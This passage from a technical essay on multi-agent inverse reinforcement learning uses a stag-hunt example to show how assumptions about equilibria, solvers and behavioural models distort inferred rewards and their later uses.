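The test is about how much of the utility function the data determine. The researchers had the demonstrators follow the kind of equilibrium the method assumed, and never varied the equilibrium.

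### Benchmarks that share a solver

Many benchmarks could not reveal a wrong equilibrium assumption, because the same algorithm generates the demonstrations and solves the game for the learner. Suppose a researcher trains two simulated hunters with $h = 3$. Both start by choosing Stag half the time, and each then adjusts its probability of Stag to raise its own payoff. The initial gradient is $4 \times 0.5 - 3 = -1$ for each hunter, so both shift to hunting hares.

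The researcher records both-Hare play and infers $h$ by forward solving with the same training procedure, which gives $h > 2$. This range contains the true value, and retraining with any value in it reproduces the demonstrations exactly. If the researcher then applied the method to real hunters who always go after the stag, it would return $h < 2$, even if the true value were above 2. The benchmark could not expose this failure because its demonstrations always came from the one equilibrium that the training procedure reaches.

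Starting from random strategies helps only a little. If the hunters take small gradient steps at the same time, one start in eight leads to both-Stag, so about a quarter of the time none of ten independent runs would reach it.

Yu and colleagues trained their experts and the MA-AIRL samplers with the same algorithm, a multi-agent version of the policy-gradient method ACKTR, and the samplers first learned to copy the demonstrations. Good imitation therefore gives little indication of whether the reward alone would lead new agents to the same equilibrium. The correlations between true and inferred returns don't settle this either, because the same training procedure can reach different equilibria in two games with highly correlated payoffs.

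In Keep-Away, Fu and colleagues produced the demonstrations by letting both agents follow their own gradients simultaneously, and they used the same kind of solver for the MA-GAIL baseline. This could make the baseline look better than it is, because the solver may favor the same equilibrium in both places. This is less of a concern for their own method, which never solves the whole game while it infers rewards. The effect was probably small here, because the two agents' interests were almost exactly opposed and the researchers found little difference when they tried another solver, fictitious play.

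Lin, Adams and Beling acknowledge a similar advantage. They say their results in the grid worlds were very accurate partly because a matching learning algorithm had generated exactly the equilibrium their method assumed.

### An experiment that changes only the equilibrium

A direct test would keep the rewards fixed and change only the equilibrium that the demonstrators play. Researchers would choose a game small enough to list its equilibria, and specify a pair of demonstrators for each one by hand instead of training them. They would give each set of demonstrations to every method separately. One set should come from the equilibrium that the method assumes. The drop in performance from that set to the others would measure the effect of the wrong assumption.

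The true rewards are the same throughout, so a method that returns a single reward should return nearly the same one each time. A method that returns a set of rewards may return a different set each time, as long as every set contains the true reward. Researchers should also solve the inferred games using several solvers and starting points, and pair the resulting agents with partners from each equilibrium.

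The earlier hunter calculations are a small version of this test. At $\lambda = 5$, an observer who assumes a QRE infers $h = 3$ from either pair of hunters. An observer who assumes an LSBRE infers about 1.5 from the pair near both-Stag and 3.5 from the pair near both-Hare.

None of the mixture experiments in the last section is a larger version of this test, because they gave each group its own rewards, used recordings of people whose rewards are unknown, or inferred no rewards. The usual measures of success, such as those in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, would be enough for a larger test if researchers reported them separately for each demonstrated equilibrium.

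### What theory says about one misunderstood agent

The single-agent theory of misspecification gives some idea of what to expect. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an observer's assumption as a behavioural model $f$, a function that turns a reward into a policy. If the agent really follows a different model $g$ and has the true reward $R^*$, an observer with unlimited data finds a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

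$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

The observer's model is robust if every $\hat R$ that satisfies this equation is close enough to $R^*$, so its robustness depends on what counts as close enough. If the inferred reward only has to have the same optimal policies as the true one, the logit model tolerates any demonstrator who tries every action and takes the best ones most often. If the inferred reward also has to rank all policies correctly, the only error the logit model tolerates is a wrong temperature. A model that assumes agents always act optimally tolerates no error under either standard.

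A wrong temperature is harmless here, but it mattered in the hunters' case, where a wrong $\lambda$ led to estimates of $h$ from −0.9 to 15. The known payoffs of 4 and 0 fixed the scale in that case, so only the estimate of the one unknown payoff, $h$, could change to compensate for the error.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with a distance between two rewards. The method removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping terms, scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two scaled rewards. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if their rankings are exactly opposite.

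By this measure, a small error in the discount factor or the transition rule can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward. For the discount factor, shaping explains why. Suppose the observer assumes $\gamma = 0.91$ and the true value is 0.90. The observer can add $0.91\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward without affecting the fit. Under the true discount factor, this term is harmless shaping plus an extra reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ for entering state $s'$. If $\Phi(s') = 1{,}000$, the extra reward is 10, which could outweigh the agent's true reward.

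The same argument applies to partners, although Skalse and Abate consider only single agents. Suppose a hunter's partner goes after the stag 60% of the time. An observer could add 10 to the hunter's payoff for a shared stag and subtract 15 from the payoff for waiting for the stag alone. These changes cancel on average with this partner, so the inferred reward still fits the hunter's behavior perfectly. With a new partner who goes after the stag 70% of the time, they add 2.5 on average to the value of Stag. A hunter with $h = 3$ would still take hares, since Stag is worth only $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$, but the observer would value Stag at 5.3 and predict that the hunter goes after the stag.

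These results are worst cases. A method that favours small rewards would not add 10 and subtract 15 needlessly, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. Their distance also ignores the size of the stakes. They prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the logit model, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. This can happen when a hunter is nearly indifferent. At $\lambda = 5$, with a partner who goes after the stag 75% of the time, a hunter with $h = 2.99$ chooses Stag 51% of the time and one with $h = 3.01$ chooses it 49% of the time. An observer who confuses the two infers the opposite preference, which is the largest possible distance, but acting on the mistake loses only 0.01 a day.

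A selection rule is also part of a behavioural model, because it determines which policy the agents follow under a given reward. Sometimes a poor fit exposes a wrong rule. In the earlier example, the pair near both-Stag at $\lambda = 5$ each take a hare about once in 128 days. The solver that follows the QRE from $\lambda = 0$ predicts a hare at most once in about 22,000 days when $h$ is below 2, and almost every day when $h$ is above 2. No value of $h$ fits, so an observer who checks the fit would know that something in the model is wrong. If the hunters never made mistakes, every $h$ below 2 would fit perfectly and the observer would have no such warning.

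### From an equilibrium to a motive

An observer who finds a reward that makes the demonstrators' behaviour an equilibrium needs several further premises to conclude that this reward is what they want.

Assuming an equilibrium means assuming that the demonstrators knew what to expect from one another. Suppose a hare is worth $h = 3$ to a hunter and a shared stag is worth 4. The hunter believes that the partner goes after the stag only 60% of the time, when in fact the partner always does. The hunter therefore expects only 2.4 from going after the stag, and takes hares. An observer who assumes an equilibrium takes the hunter's expectations to be correct and infers $h \ge 4$. More recordings of the same days would not correct this error, but asking the hunter about the partner would.

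The observer must also model the right game. Suppose a hunter who takes hares while the partner waits at the stag gets 5, and hunters who both take hares get 3 each. If they hunted for only one day, both would abandon the stag. If they meet every day with $\gamma = 0.9$, and each would stop cooperating for good after a betrayal, then staying with the stag is worth 40 and betraying the partner is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 30 = 32$. They therefore stay with the stag for the sake of future hunts. An observer who treats each day as a separate game wrongly concludes that a hare taken alone is worth at most 4 to them, when it is worth 5.

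If the method uses a selection rule, that rule must also be right. Even then, many rewards usually pass the test, so the observer needs a criterion for choosing among them. For both-Stag play, a penalty on large rewards gives $h = 0$, a preference for the widest separation between the two actions gives the lowest value the observer allows, and a bell-shaped prior centred on 3 gives $h = 3$. The hunters' behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because of the observer's criterion.

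Finally, the candidate rewards must include the true one. In Chicken, the candidates ignored the other driver's action and so could not represent the conflict between the drivers. As a result, the inferred game had no conflict.

Skalse and Abate cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot learn both a single agent's reward and its behavioural model from the same data if the observer's only guide is to prefer the simplest combination of the two. Different combinations of the hunters' tastes and conventions produced identical records, which raises a similar problem. Separating tastes from conventions requires outside evidence, such as market prices, interviews or observations of the same hunter with several partners.

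### Four uses of an inferred reward

Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inferred rewards to imitate someone and using them to learn what that person wants. Only the second use requires the reward to be correct. Four uses are worth distinguishing in games, because a wrong equilibrium assumption affects each one differently.

Describing motives is the most demanding use of an inferred reward, because all the premises above have to hold. An observer who has seen one pair of hunters always take hares should report any bound on $h$ together with the assumption behind it. An observer who can't defend a selection rule would describe the motives more honestly by reporting the full range that the solution concept allows, even if that range is too wide to be much use.

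Predicting how the same group will behave under the same conditions is the least demanding task. Copying the group's behaviour is enough, and inferring rewards can make the prediction worse. In Keep-Away, for example, the first agent earned much less with Fu and colleagues' inferred rewards than with direct copying.

The inferred reward matters once conditions change. Suppose hunters who always go after the stag learn that the price of hares is about to rise. If a hare is currently worth $h = 3$, they will stay with the stag until the increase exceeds 1. An observer who assumed risk dominance might have inferred $h = 1.9$. If this observer holds each partner's behaviour fixed, they predict a switch at an increase of 2.1, which is far too late. If they solve the game again using risk dominance, they predict a switch at 0.1, which is far too early.

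An inferred reward can reliably predict play with new partners only if it is right for behaviour that the demonstrators may never have faced. A hunter who knows a partner's habits should choose Stag if the partner does so more than $h/4$ of the time. An observer with the wrong $h$ therefore predicts the wrong choice whenever the partner's rate of choosing Stag lies between the true threshold of 75% and the inferred one. The last column of the table gives the most that an agent could lose per day by acting on the inferred $h$ with such a partner.

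| Observer's assumption and data | Inferred $h$ | Partners for whom the prediction is wrong | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE with the correct precision, either pair | 3 | None | 0 |
| Risk dominance, both-Stag | 1.9 | Stag on 47.5–75% of days | 1.1 |
| LSBRE, pair near both-Stag | 1.52 | Stag on 38–75% of days | 1.48 |
| LSBRE, pair near both-Hare | 3.5 | Stag on 75–87.5% of days | 0.5 |
| Team with a prior mean of 3, both-Hare | 4 | Stag on 75–100% of days | 1 |

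All of these observers correctly predict that the hunter will take hares when paired with a partner who almost never goes after the stag, so tests with extreme partners would miss the errors. The auction is the best experimental evidence about this use, and it suggests that inferred rewards can transfer well if the observer already knows the form of the payoffs.

Training new agents is different because the people who train them can influence which equilibrium they reach, and using the true reward does not guarantee a good result. Two new hunters who start out equally likely to choose stag or hare, and who train with the true value $h = 3$, end up taking hares and earning 3 a day each, although the demonstrators earned 4. If they train with the false value of 1.9, they learn to hunt stag and earn 4. The observer chose 1.9 because it makes this kind of solver reproduce both-Stag, so the inferred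 reward reflects the demonstrators' convention as well as their preference.

The inferred reward is therefore a useful training signal for two agents who will only work with each other. But if one of them later joins a partner who goes after the stag 60% of the time, it will go after the stag too and earn an average of 2.4 a day instead of 3. When agents have many more than two actions, training can also lead to joint behaviour that nobody demonstrated, and the losses, as measured by Freihaut and Ramponi's Nash gap, can then be much larger. Before deploying such agents, developers should train them several times from different starting points and test them with partners who follow other conventions.
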